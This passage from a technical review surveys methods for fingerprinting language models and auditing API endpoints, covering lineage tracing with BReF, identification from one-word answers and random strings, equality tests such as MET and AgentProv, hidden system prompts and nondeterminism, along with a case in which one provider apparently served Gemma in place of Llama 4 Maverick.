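If fine-tuning adds a fixed amount to the logit of "A" on every prompt, that amount cancels in Δz_A, just as a shared shift in embeddings cancels for ZeroPrint. The last term changes, but by the same amount for all four letters.

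BReF doesn't remove this common amount. Subtracting the average of the four log-ratios for each edit would remove it, raising the cosine in the example above from 0.78 to 0.93. A different temperature would then multiply all of a model's reactions by the same factor, so the score would not depend on temperature, apart from the effects of rounding and the floor that BReF puts on tiny probabilities. Without the subtraction, temperature has a small effect. When Zeng and colleagues rescaled the two models' probabilities with different temperatures, from 0.7 to 1.3, BReF found 21 or 22 of the 22 parents in their main test.

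### What each part contributes

In that test, each of 22 models has a publicly documented direct parent, and BReF ranks 18 or 19 candidates for it. Random guessing would put about one of the 22 parents first. BReF put all 22 first, more than any of the earlier methods that Zeng and colleagues ran on the same models. They also changed parts of BReF to see which ones mattered:

| What the comparison used | Questions | Parents ranked first |
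|---|---|---|
| Direction of the changes (BReF) | 25 with the strongest joint reaction | 22 |
| Direction of the changes | 25 on which the suspect reacts most | 21 |
| Direction of the changes | All 971 | 19 |
| Direction of the changes | 25 at random, average of 50 draws | 18.0 |
| Direction of the changes | 25 with the weakest joint reaction | 18 |
| Similarity in the size of the reactions | 25 with the strongest joint reaction | 14 |
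| Most likely option only | All 971 | 14 |

The results support using direction. Comparing only the sizes of the reactions found 14 parents, statistically significantly fewer than 22 (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). But this control keeps one number per question where BReF keeps 52, so it discards much more than direction. A control that kept all 52 sizes and dropped only the plus and minus signs would be more informative.

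Han and colleagues found independent support for comparing two models' reactions to the same edit, using SetPrint's text-based reactions. Simply averaging these matched comparisons gave an AUC of 0.755, while six measures that don't directly compare reactions to the same edit had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.72.

The evidence for choosing questions by the size of the reaction is weaker. The 25 questions with the weakest reactions did as well as 25 random ones, though we would expect them to do worse if small reactions carried little information. The 25 with the strongest reactions did better than either set, but Zeng and colleagues found no significant advantage over using all 971 questions, or over choosing by the suspect's reactions alone.

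### How much the edits add

A simpler fingerprint compares the probabilities themselves rather than how they change. Zeng and colleagues tried four versions, which each found between 17 and 19 parents. The best used log-probabilities and found 19, only three fewer than BReF.

Their significance test uses only the suspects on which two methods disagree. Here there are three, and BReF was right on all of them. If the methods were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same method 25% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. A control would have to miss at least six parents for a method with a perfect score to beat it at p < 0.05. The benchmark is therefore too small to show whether the edits help find the right parent.

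The static controls are also hard to interpret. The paper doesn't define "Absolute-logP", the version that found 19 parents, or "Identity-logP", which found 18, though the second name suggests that it uses only the unedited questions. It's also unclear whether these controls used the selected 25 questions or all 971. If they used all 971, the fair comparison is with the version of BReF that did too, which found 19 parents, the same number as Absolute-logP.

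There is better evidence that the edits help separate a model's parent from models of other families. Changes on all 971 questions gave an AUC of 0.9995, compared with 0.971 for the best static control. Zeng and colleagues give no significance test for this difference.

Static probabilities can also be informative on a much larger scale. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 models by the log-probability each gives to 10,000 fixed texts. Of the ten models closest to Llama-3 8B, nine had Llama 3 in their names. But the ten closest to CodeGemma 2B, Google's coding model, were all coding models from other makers. Static probabilities partly reflect what a model was trained to do, which can hide its descent. Changes in probability may be less affected by a model's training purpose, but the BReF benchmark offers little evidence either way, because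 only three of its 22 suspects were fine-tuned for code, mathematics or another specific task.

### How the perfect score depends on the settings

BReF found all 22 parents only within a narrow range of settings. The number of selected questions had an irregular effect:

| Questions selected | Parents ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 20 | 21 |
| 25, 26 or 27 | 22 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 21 |
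| 100 | 19 |

Zeng and colleagues describe 25 as a predefined setting, so they may have been lucky. There is no obvious reason why 27 questions should work better than 30, and the swings suggest that a difference of one or two parents is mostly noise. One well-chosen question with its 13 edits was enough to find 18 parents, so most of the benchmark's cases must be fairly easy.

Removing edits also lowered the score. BReF found an average of 18.4 parents with five randomly chosen edits and 21.0 with 12. The average was still rising at 12 edits, so 13 may not be enough for a harder benchmark.

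In what may be the most useful check, Zeng and colleagues reordered the answer options. Reordering often changes a model's answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), a study of 41 models, found that answers change mainly when the two leading options are close in probability, and that the changing answers lean towards the letters a model favours. To allow for the new positions, Zeng and colleagues matched the options by content before comparing models. Across three new orders, BReF found 20, 18 and 20 parents.

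Both models in each pair saw the options in the same new order, so the drop doesn't come from a mismatch between them. The reordered prompts are in effect new questions, and the method's other settings stayed the same, so 18 to 20 is a better guess than 22 at how BReF would do on fresh questions. The original order may also be unusual, because the correct answer was always A in the 195 questions that had one recorded. In those questions, preferring the letter A had the same effect as preferring the right answer.

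After reordering, BReF made errors only on the Qwen family, which accounts for eight of the 22 suspects and has several closely related versions for general use, code and mathematics. Across the three new orders, it found the right parent for these eight suspects in 16 of 24 attempts. It made no errors on the other 14 suspects, so its performance on an average family is a poor guide to how well it can distinguish close relatives.

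Quantized copies of small models could be harder to trace to their parents than the benchmark suggests. BReF identified the parents of all six quantized models in it, but these have about 7 billion weights each. Khan and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization can change which questions a small model is sensitive to. For each question, they measured how often a model's answer changed when they reordered the options. The correlation of these rates between the original and the 4-bit copy was 0.64 for a model with 1.7 billion weights and only 0.20 for one with 0.6 billion. They used a very simple form of quantization that lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so better methods would probably do less damage. Still, if a copy no longer reacts to the same questions as its parent, BReF may have few good questions on which to compare them.

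### When an auditor can get the probabilities

BReF needs the probabilities of all four letters. Most endpoints in the 2025 OpenRouter survey returned no log-probabilities, and the rest returned only a short list of the most likely tokens. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Fireworks AI and Azure returned five tokens, xAI eight and the other providers 20. If a model gives "A" nearly all the probability, "The", a line break or "A" with a space may be more likely than "D", so "D" can be missing from a list of five.

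These unlikely letters can contribute as much to BReF's score as letters the model often chooses, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% has the same log-ratio as a change from 40% to 80%. Estimating the probabilities from sampled answers would therefore be impractical, since an auditor would need about a thousand answers to see a 0.1% option once on average.

Closed models are even harder to fingerprint this way. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off, which is possible for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic states that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. Even if a reasoning model returned probabilities for its final answer, they would depend on the reasoning it had just sampled, which would bring back the sampling noise that BReF avoids.

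Zeng and colleagues ran all 34 models themselves, and when they repeated the measurements on two Falcon models, they got identical probabilities. Live endpoints show small random variation. Choosing questions whose answer probabilities change a lot when the prompt changes should help with this, but nobody has yet reported testing BReF on a live endpoint.

The number of requests is another obstacle, because the auditor has to measure a suspect's reactions to all 971 questions before BReF can select 25. An auditor with a local copy of the only candidate parent could choose the 25 questions from the parent's reactions alone, then send the suspect only 350 prompts. Zeng and colleagues tested only the reverse, choosing the questions from the suspect's reactions alone. This found 21 of the 22 parents but saved no requests.

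## Recognising a model among known candidates from short answers

An auditor who suspects a substitution usually wants to know which model is behind the endpoint, and an equality test can't identify it. The test can also fail an endpoint for differences that many customers would accept, such as slightly lower numerical precision. An auditor can instead store profiles of many known models and find the one that best fits the endpoint's answers. Two companies' copies of Llama then both count as Llama, even if a sensitive test could tell them apart, as long as each is closer to the stored Llama profile than to any other.

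Matching also has a statistical advantage. An equality test has to allow for any possible difference, while a matching method only has to choose between listed candidates, so it can concentrate on the answers that separate them. Extra candidates cost little in principle. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate that an ideal method needs roughly this many requests:

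$$m\approx\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{I}$$

Here K is the number of candidates, δ is the acceptable error rate, and I is the amount of evidence one answer gives for telling apart the two candidates that are hardest to separate. With δ at 5%, going from 17 candidates to 94 takes only about 29% more requests if I stays the same. In practice, the value of I will probably fall, because a larger collection tends to include more closely related models.

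Zhang, Zhang and Qin compare their own matching method, IRIS, with the equality tests MET and RUT.

### Eight queries and a trained encoder

LLMmap, the tool that matched two GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, is an early example. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for queries that different models answer differently, but that each model answers similarly under any system prompt or temperature. They collected about 50 and used a greedy search to pick eight that worked well together.

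The query "Who created you?" was useful, even though models' answers to it are often false. One small Qwen2 model answered that it came from DeepMind, and a Phi-3 model answered that it was GPT-4. A false answer can identify a model as well as a true one if it is consistent. Harmful requests also helped, because the wording of refusals differs between models.

LLMmap converts each query and answer into an embedding, and a small neural network combines the eight results. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on 75 simulated applications per model, with varied system prompts and settings, and tested it on settings it hadn't seen. The version presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 picked the right model out of 42 in 95.3% of tests, and in 90% when given only the first three queries. Its worst result, about 85%, was on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with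 close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned copy. This kind of confusion would be useful to an owner looking for models derived from their own.

A second version stores a signature for each model, so an auditor can add a model without retraining the network. It identified the correct model in 91% of tests, and in 81.2% when that model was added to the database only after training. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the 42 models date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

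### Counting one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) recognises models without using a neural network. Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." At temperature 1, each model gave at least eight usable answers to at least 90 of the questions. Models largely agree on such questions, but a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. For example, a model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" will probably answer "petrichor" again.

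A model's profile is a count of its answers to each question. To identify a suspect, the auditor collects new answers and gives every stored model a score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i \log\frac{k_i+0.1}{t_i+0.1\,v_i}$$

The sum covers all the suspect's answers. For answer i, k_i is the number of times the stored model gave the same answer to the same question, t_i is the total number of answers it gave to that question, and v_i is one more than the number of distinct answers to that question across all the models. The method picks the stored model with the highest score.

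Suppose the suspect answers "petrichor". Model A gave that answer 6 times out of 8, model B never did, and the stored models gave 20 distinct answers to the question. The formula estimates the probability of "petrichor" as 6.1/10.1, or about 60%, for A and 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, for B. The ratio is 61, and its natural logarithm is 4.1, so the answer favours A by 4.1 nats, the unit for evidence measured this way. If the suspect's next answer is one that B gave six times and A twice, A's lead shrinks by about 1.1 nats.

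Without the added 0.1, a single word missing from B's profile would have probability zero under B, making B's score minus infinity and ruling it out. But eight answers are too few to show that B's true probability is 1%. If B answered "petrichor" 5% of the time, the word would still be missing from its profile about two times in three, and the evidence for A should be only about 2.7 nats. Such errors matter less as the auditor adds questions. Changing 0.1 to 0.01 made no real difference to accuracy, while changing it to 1 lowered it by about five percentage points.

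This is a naive Bayes classifier. It is "naive" because it treats the answers as independent once the model is known. Each question is sent in a separate request, so this assumption is much better here than for the words in a document, where it is often poor.

To test the method, Parikh built profiles from six of the eight answers to each question and identified models from the other two, repeating this until every answer had been in the test set:

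| Questions | Correct model, asked once | Correct model, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. With 40 answers to spend, 40 questions asked once did slightly better than 20 asked twice.

The questions in the table were drawn at random, but an auditor can identify more models by choosing them. Ten selected questions asked twice identified 81.1% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. Parikh selected the questions using one half of the answers and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. The two selections shared only four of their first ten questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile), which suggests that many questions carry similar information. An auditor could probably keep a private set of questions without losing much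 accuracy.

### Why distances do badly with one or two answers

A more obvious method would be to turn the suspect's answers into a distribution for each question and find the stored model with the most similar distributions. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

H is entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

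Parikh compared the two approaches on the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times. Given one answer to each of 40 questions, the naive Bayes score identified 92% of models and the Jensen–Shannon distance identified 65%. A third method, which counted how often the suspect gave each model's most common answer, identified 76%.

The distance has trouble because a single answer, treated as a distribution, looks like a model that always gives that answer. This favours candidates with little variety. Suppose model A answers "lavender" seven times in eight and "petrichor" once, while model B always answers "lavender". The auditor asks A the question once:

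| A's answer | Probability | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lavender" | 7/8 | 0.066 | 0 |
| "petrichor" | 1/8 | 0.717 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.147 | 0.125 |

On average, a single answer from A is closer to B's profile than to A's. The more questions like this one the auditor asks, once each, the more likely the method is to mistake A for B. Asking each question twice still isn't quite enough, because the average distance is then 0.089 to A's profile and 0.084 to B's.

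The naive Bayes score doesn't have this problem. "Lavender" favours B by only 0.13 nats, but "petrichor" favours A by 2.4, so the average favours A. Counting favourite answers can't separate the two models, because both have the same favourite.

We should therefore expect the distance to improve with more answers per question, and it did. When Parikh asked each of 40 questions twice instead of once, accuracy rose from 65% to 85% with the distance and from 92% to 97% with the naive Bayes score.

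### Why models' "random" choices differ

Other methods involve asking the model to choose at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

The server draws tokens at random using the model's probabilities, so the choice is fair only if the model gives all 100 numbers equal probability, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. Its probabilities depend on how often each number appears in the training text, how the vocabulary divides numbers into tokens, and what later training rewarded, all of which differ between models.

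In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and examined the probability of each word at each step. For most pairs, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps one word was clearly more likely, so the sequence depended more on the model's biases than on the server's random draws.

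Bruckner used these habits mainly to verify claims about a model's identity. The study collected answers from 165 models to ten tasks, such as naming a random colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, for 40 combinations of task and language. To check a claim, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between suspect and reference for each combination and accepts the claim if the average distance is below a threshold. The distance works much better with the 15 or so answers per combination collected for most models than with one answer. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6%.

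These rates are too high for identifying a specific model. If 7.3% of false claims pass, then on average about 12 of the other 164 models would pass as the claimed one. Bruckner reports no accuracy for exact identification. The nearest profile belonged to the right family for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance.

### Identifying models from random strings

IRIS identifies a model from short random strings that it prompts the model to write, for example eight digits or 16 bits. It calculates 179 features of each reply, such as how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow each other and how long the runs are. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses these features to give each stored model a probability. IRIS adds up the logarithms of each model's probabilities over all replies and picks the model with the highest total. If every model is equally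 likely at the start, this is the same rule as Parikh's, with a trained classifier in place of the counts.

FLIPS prompts a model for a sequence of 500 symbols and calculates 57 statistics from it, more than half of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. Its task is harder because it treats each configuration of a model as a separate candidate. The 237 candidates come from only 25 models, run with different temperatures, system prompts or quantization.

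| Method | Candidates | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 17 endpoints | 1 | about 68% |
| IRIS | 17 endpoints | 8 | about 96% |
| IRIS | 45 models | 8 | 85% |
| IRIS | 45 models | 16 | 90% |
| IRIS | 45 models | 48 | 96% |
| FLIPS | 237 configurations | 8 | 60.1% |
| FLIPS | 237 configurations | 32 | 76.6% |
| FLIPS | 237 configurations | 64 | 82.6% |

IRIS needs fewer requests than the one-word method, perhaps because eight digits can carry more information than one word. But nobody has run both methods on the same candidate models, so their accuracies don't show which is better.

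Part of IRIS's result on the 45 models could have come from formatting, since about 13 of them put extra text before the digits. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin kept only the 32 models whose replies had similar lengths, accuracy with eight requests was still 83%. The choice of features seems to matter less than the request. On the 17 endpoints, an ordinary text classifier given the same replies reached 94% with eight requests. With 32 requests it reached 99.9%, slightly more than IRIS, though it could also use formatting that IRIS is designed to ignore. Asking for longer strings didn't reliably help, so an auditor should use the budget for more requests.

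FLIPS rarely mistakes one model for another. Most of its errors are between two system prompts or two quantization levels of the same model. A version of LLMmap retrained on the 237 configurations identified the right one at most 33.4% of the time. That comparison favours FLIPS, because LLMmap's queries were chosen to get the same answers from a model however it is configured, and LLMmap had 40 training samples per configuration while FLIPS had 300.

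The first version of the FLIPS paper reported 96.2% accuracy with eight requests, a figure that *Forty Questions* still quotes in rounded form. That accuracy came from a data error. Some of the randomness tests return no value for some sequences, and the code filled each gap with the average for that sequence's configuration before separating the training and test data, so the filled-in number revealed the right answer. Without the error, the original method was right only 24.6% of the time. Richardeau and colleagues then improved the method to reach the figures in the table.

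### Models with no stored profile

All the accuracies so far are for closed-set identification, which assumes that the suspect is one of the stored models. Open-set identification also allows the answer "unknown". (Pasquini and colleagues use "open-set" more broadly, to include their version with an extendable database, which still returns the nearest signature unless a separate check rejects it.)

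Giving an unknown model the wrong name may do little harm if the auditor only wants to check a claim, because the result still shows that the suspect doesn't match the claimed model. A more serious error occurs when a substitute with no profile, such as an older release from the same maker, passes because its nearest neighbour is the claimed model.

Parikh hasn't tested a way to answer "unknown", and the methods that can give this answer are not very good at it. LLMmap's separate check was right about 82% of the time. When Richardeau and colleagues removed a tenth of the configurations from the database, FLIPS flagged 41.1% of the samples from the missing configurations as unknown, but only 22.9% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 samples, including 96 from missing configurations, it would raise about 172 flags, of which about 133 would be wrong.

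This test was hard because the database nearly always contained a configuration very similar to the missing one. In nine cases out of ten, FLIPS matched the missing configuration to one that differed from it in a single respect, such as temperature. When every missing configuration differed from all the stored ones in at least two respects, the AUC for detecting unknown configurations rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

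A larger database can correctly identify more models, but it also makes unknown models harder to notice, because an unknown model is more likely to resemble one of the stored profiles. At a threshold that accepts 95% of samples from known models, IRIS rejected 26% of samples from unknown models with the 17-endpoint collection and only 11% with the 45-model collection.

Profiles also go out of date, though this seems to happen slowly for models that haven't changed. Parikh retested 14 models between a few weeks and three months after the first answers, and their most frequent answers were unchanged on 89% of questions. A quick retest on a later day, with 31 questions asked twice, identified 98% of these models among all 94. But Bruckner warns that profiles drift when a company updates a model, and has not measured how they change over many months.

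The collection as a whole goes out of date sooner, because companies keep releasing models. Claude Haiku 5.5 was released too late to be among Parikh's 94 models, so the method would match its answers to another model. Adding it would take 768 one-word answers and no retraining, whereas adding it to IRIS or FLIPS would mean retraining their classifiers.

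## Whether a changed system prompt or server counts as a different model

An endpoint can match the stored profile of the model it claims to run and still fail an equality test. Researchers disagree about what that failure means. Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentProv, call it a false positive if the endpoint is running the claimed model's weights, and argue that MET and RUT can lead auditors to accuse honest providers.

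The disagreement is about which hypothesis the test should address. The answers that reach a user depend on the weights W, on any text s that the provider adds to the prompt, and on the server h, meaning its hardware, software and numerical precision. For the prompts it uses, an equality test checks whether:

$$P(y\mid x;\,W,s,h)=P(y\mid x;\,W_0,s_0,h_0)$$

Here W denotes the weights of the model being tested and W₀ those of the reference model. An accusation of substitution is the claim that W differs from W₀, which is narrower than the claim that the two output distributions differ. If an honest provider adds a system prompt that changes the answers, the distributions differ and the test correctly rejects equality, but this does not show that the weights differ.

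Defenders of equality tests can add that users only receive answers, so a hidden instruction to keep replies short may bother a customer more than light quantization would. Leshin and colleagues take this view, and list system prompts and sampling settings among the changes their monitoring system should catch. An auditor can also widen the null hypothesis, as Gao and colleagues did when they passed endpoints that matched either of two precisions. But nobody can list every system prompt a provider might add. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that even a rejection by AgentProv doesn't prove substitution or misconduct.

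So both sides could interpret a failed test the same way. The remaining empirical question is how often honest differences, such as a changed system prompt or server, make a test reject. If this happens often, a rejection is only weak evidence that the weights differ.

### Adding a system prompt to unchanged weights

To measure this, Wang and colleagues took five open models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights and changed only the system message. They compared each model under three different system messages with the same model under none. This is how many of the five models each test rejected:

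| System message | MET | RUT | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 15 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

LLMmap is normally used to identify a model from a list, so the team adapted it into an equality test on embeddings of the answers. AgentProv rejected only Gemma 3 1B, which wrote its tool calls in a different format under the long prompt.

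A single space was enough to make MET reject three of the five models. But the space may have changed more than one token of the model's input, because in many chat templates a system message adds its own markers or replaces a default message.

Fifteen results from five models are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for AgentProv's rate would run from about 0.2% to 32% even if the results were independent, and they aren't, because a model that reacts to one system prompt is likely to react to another. MET rejected four of the five models at least once and AgentProv rejected one, so the two tests differ on three models. Three disagreements would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

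A second experiment, with six models (four of them from the first experiment) and two longer system prompts, gives some support. Under a safety preamble, AgentProv rejected none of the six models, MET rejected four and RUT rejected all six. Under a prompt from an agent framework, with instructions to make one well-formed call from a fixed set of tools, AgentProv rejected two, while MET again rejected four and RUT all six. AgentProv's advantage is smaller under the agent prompt, and a company that sells models for use with tools might well add a prompt of this kind.

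These rates also depend on how much data the auditor collects. MET used 1,250 answers from each model, five times as many as in its original simulations, and a larger sample lets a test detect smaller effects. AgentProv's null hypothesis does not allow for hidden prompts either. It tolerates them because they usually have little effect on tool choice, so with enough requests it would also reject a model whose system prompt shifted its tool choices slightly.

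### Looking for hidden prompts in the token count

Providers charge by the token, so they report how many input tokens they processed. An auditor who has the model's tokenizer and official chat template can calculate how many tokens a message should take. If the provider reports more, it may have added text.

Wang and colleagues ran this check on 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open models and found that 44% departed from the official template. That figure is not the share with hidden prompts, because only nine endpoints reported a constant surplus of tokens. For five of those, the surplus was a single token, which is too short for an instruction and may be a stray marker. The other endpoints that departed from the template reported too few tokens, gave counts that varied between identical calls, or differed from the expected count in some other way.

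Even the largest surplus, 25 tokens at an endpoint for Llama 3.2 3B, may be harmless. Llama's official template adds a short block with the date, which the team left out of its own count because providers may legitimately omit it. A provider that keeps the block will therefore seem to have added about 25 tokens, including the markers around it.

The team then ran all three tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints, using local copies of the models as references:

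| Endpoint | Extra tokens | MET | RUT | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | reject | reject | reject |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 | reject | accept | accept |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | accept | reject | accept |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | reject | reject | accept |
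| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | reject | accept | accept |
| Mistral Nemo | 0 | reject | reject | reject |

Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden prompts affect MET's results but not AgentProv's. The table is consistent with this explanation but is only weak evidence for it. MET rejected all five endpoints with extra tokens, but it also rejected three of the four without them. Even if extra tokens made no difference, there would be a 44% chance that the one endpoint MET accepted was among those four.

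Providers disclose neither the weights they run nor the system prompts they add, so there is no ground truth to settle the matter. When MET rejects an endpoint and AgentProv accepts it, the cause could be a hidden prompt or a change to the weights that AgentProv misses. AgentProv missed such a change in another of the team's experiments, where it accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B that MET and RUT rejected.

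A normal token count doesn't rule out added text either. When Parikh asked models on OpenRouter for today's date, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and three others answered correctly, although OpenRouter billed only 11 or 12 tokens for the question. A model can't give the current date reliably without receiving it as input, so these models received unbilled information. The same question used 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7. For a closed model, then, even the official endpoint may not show how the weights behave on their own, and an equality test that uses it as the reference will treat any text the endpoint adds as part of the model.

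### Ninety-six endpoints and one impostor

*Forty Questions* includes a larger audit, which cost $7.20 and uses both approaches on the same answers. Parikh sent 96 one-word questions, four times each, to individual providers on OpenRouter, and was able to score 96 endpoints for 13 open models.

Parikh matched each endpoint to the closest of 94 stored profiles, and 92 endpoints matched their claimed model while four did not. The study also ran an equality test that compared each endpoint with the pooled answers of the same model's other hosts. The test flagged 22 endpoints, after a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flags. These included all four mismatches, but the other 18 had matched their claimed model. At most four of the flags therefore indicate a different model, and Parikh could confirm only one.

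Some of the 18 probably differ in a setting. For example, 11 of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls. Others among the 18 may have been flagged only because of the answers they were compared with. Llama 4 Maverick had three hosts, one of which was serving another model. That host supplied half of the answers that the test compared with those of each other host, and the test flagged both of the others.

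The stored profiles could also have been contaminated, because OpenRouter had chosen the hosts when Parikh collected the profiles. Parikh rebuilt each profile from the claimed model's other matching hosts and scored the endpoints again. All four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints that could be rescored still matched.

The host that wasn't serving Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of substitution in these audits. Its closest match was Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94. Its answers favoured Gemma over Maverick by an average of 7 nats per question, whereas answers from the median matching endpoint favoured the claimed model over its best rival by 1.6 nats. The endpoint was asked for its name three times and answered "Gemma 4" twice. The other two hosts always named Llama and Meta.

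The bill provided independent evidence:

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 20 tokens | 20 | 15 |
| Any instructions received | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

A hidden prompt would add the same number of tokens to every message. This endpoint's counts exceed Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3 tokens, which suggests a different tokenizer, and they match Gemma's exactly. When Parikh reported the finding, the provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October 2026 the endpoint was no longer listed.

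The other three mismatches show that a changed setting can also be mistaken for a different model. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2 and, unlike the other hosts' endpoints, answered without reasoning. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the other hosts, the three that still gave one-word answers also matched Kimi K2. The endpoint was therefore probably running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, though one-word answers can't rule out Kimi K2.

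The remaining two cases are unresolved. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 most resembled a later release, Mistral Small 2603. The company may have been serving the newer model under the old name, or a fixed 12-token prefix may have changed the answers. An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash first matched a Qwen model and four days later matched Grok 4.5, so neither match is good evidence of what it was running.

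### How much a system prompt hurts identification

A hidden prompt also makes identification less accurate, though usually not useless. When Parikh retested 14 models with 31 questions asked twice, the one-word method was right 98% of the time without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant.", and 86% with a prompt that named the model Ava and gave it a friendly personality.

The two system prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on the prompt and the number of questions. Collecting four answers to each question recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy under the two prompts to 94% and 91%. Both prompts were a single short sentence, and a long prompt written for a particular service could lower accuracy more.

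Moving a model to another host seems to matter less. In a blind test, Parikh used profiles collected through OpenRouter to identify ten models served directly by the provider DeepInfra. The method identified all ten with the full set of questions and eight with the best 20. OpenRouter may have sent some of the original questions to DeepInfra, which would have made the test slightly easier.

### Why the same weights give different answers

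Servers can give different answers even when they run identical weights with identical prompts. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010.

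A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The programs that do this on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, may split a sum differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together and changes with demand. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason that endpoints give varying answers at temperature 0. The ordinary computation of a model's answer avoids operations that depend on the order in which parallel computations finish, although that unpredictable order had been the usual explanation. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but each user's results vary because other people's requests change the batch.

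Tiny rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature 0, according to a Thinking Machines result that Parikh cites. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can change a model's answers under greedy decoding. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, since a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

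Lasting differences between servers matter more for an equality test than fluctuations in load. Load that varies in the same way while the auditor collects both samples adds similar noise to each. But a server that always uses different kernels, or stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, has a slightly different output distribution, which a large enough sample will reveal.

### Different hosts, and the same host twice

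Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS, their method based on random strings, to compare hosts of the same open model. They collected 80 replies to each of two prompts from every host and trained a classifier to tell pairs of hosts apart. Across three models, the classifier could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception was two hosts that both ran Llama 3.3 70B in 16-bit formats.

They reported only the more revealing of the two prompts for each pair, which makes false alarms more likely but can't account for 14 out of 15. The cause of the differences is less certain. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute them to precision and kernels, and precision fits some of the results. For example, a host running DeepSeek's model in 4 bits was easy to tell from one running it in 8 bits, with an AUC of 0.97.

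The classifier could use single replies to distinguish two hosts almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), even though both advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral Nemo. Rounding seems unlikely to have such a large effect. A hidden prompt, a different chat template or different decoding settings could also explain the result, but the comparison doesn't separate these causes. Without a trusted reference, it also can't show which host is closer to the original model.

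An endpoint may respond differently to the same request from one day to the next. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a language model as a judge that ranks ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. Before collecting the data, they decided that the judge would have to return the same ranking for at least 99% of 100 requests repeated the next day. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, although the repeated requests were byte-identical.

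This result overstates the change, because swapping two nearly tied solutions anywhere in the list counts as a failure. The judge's first choice stayed the same in 95 cases, as did about 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons. The result still matters to an auditor who might treat changed answers as evidence of a changed model.

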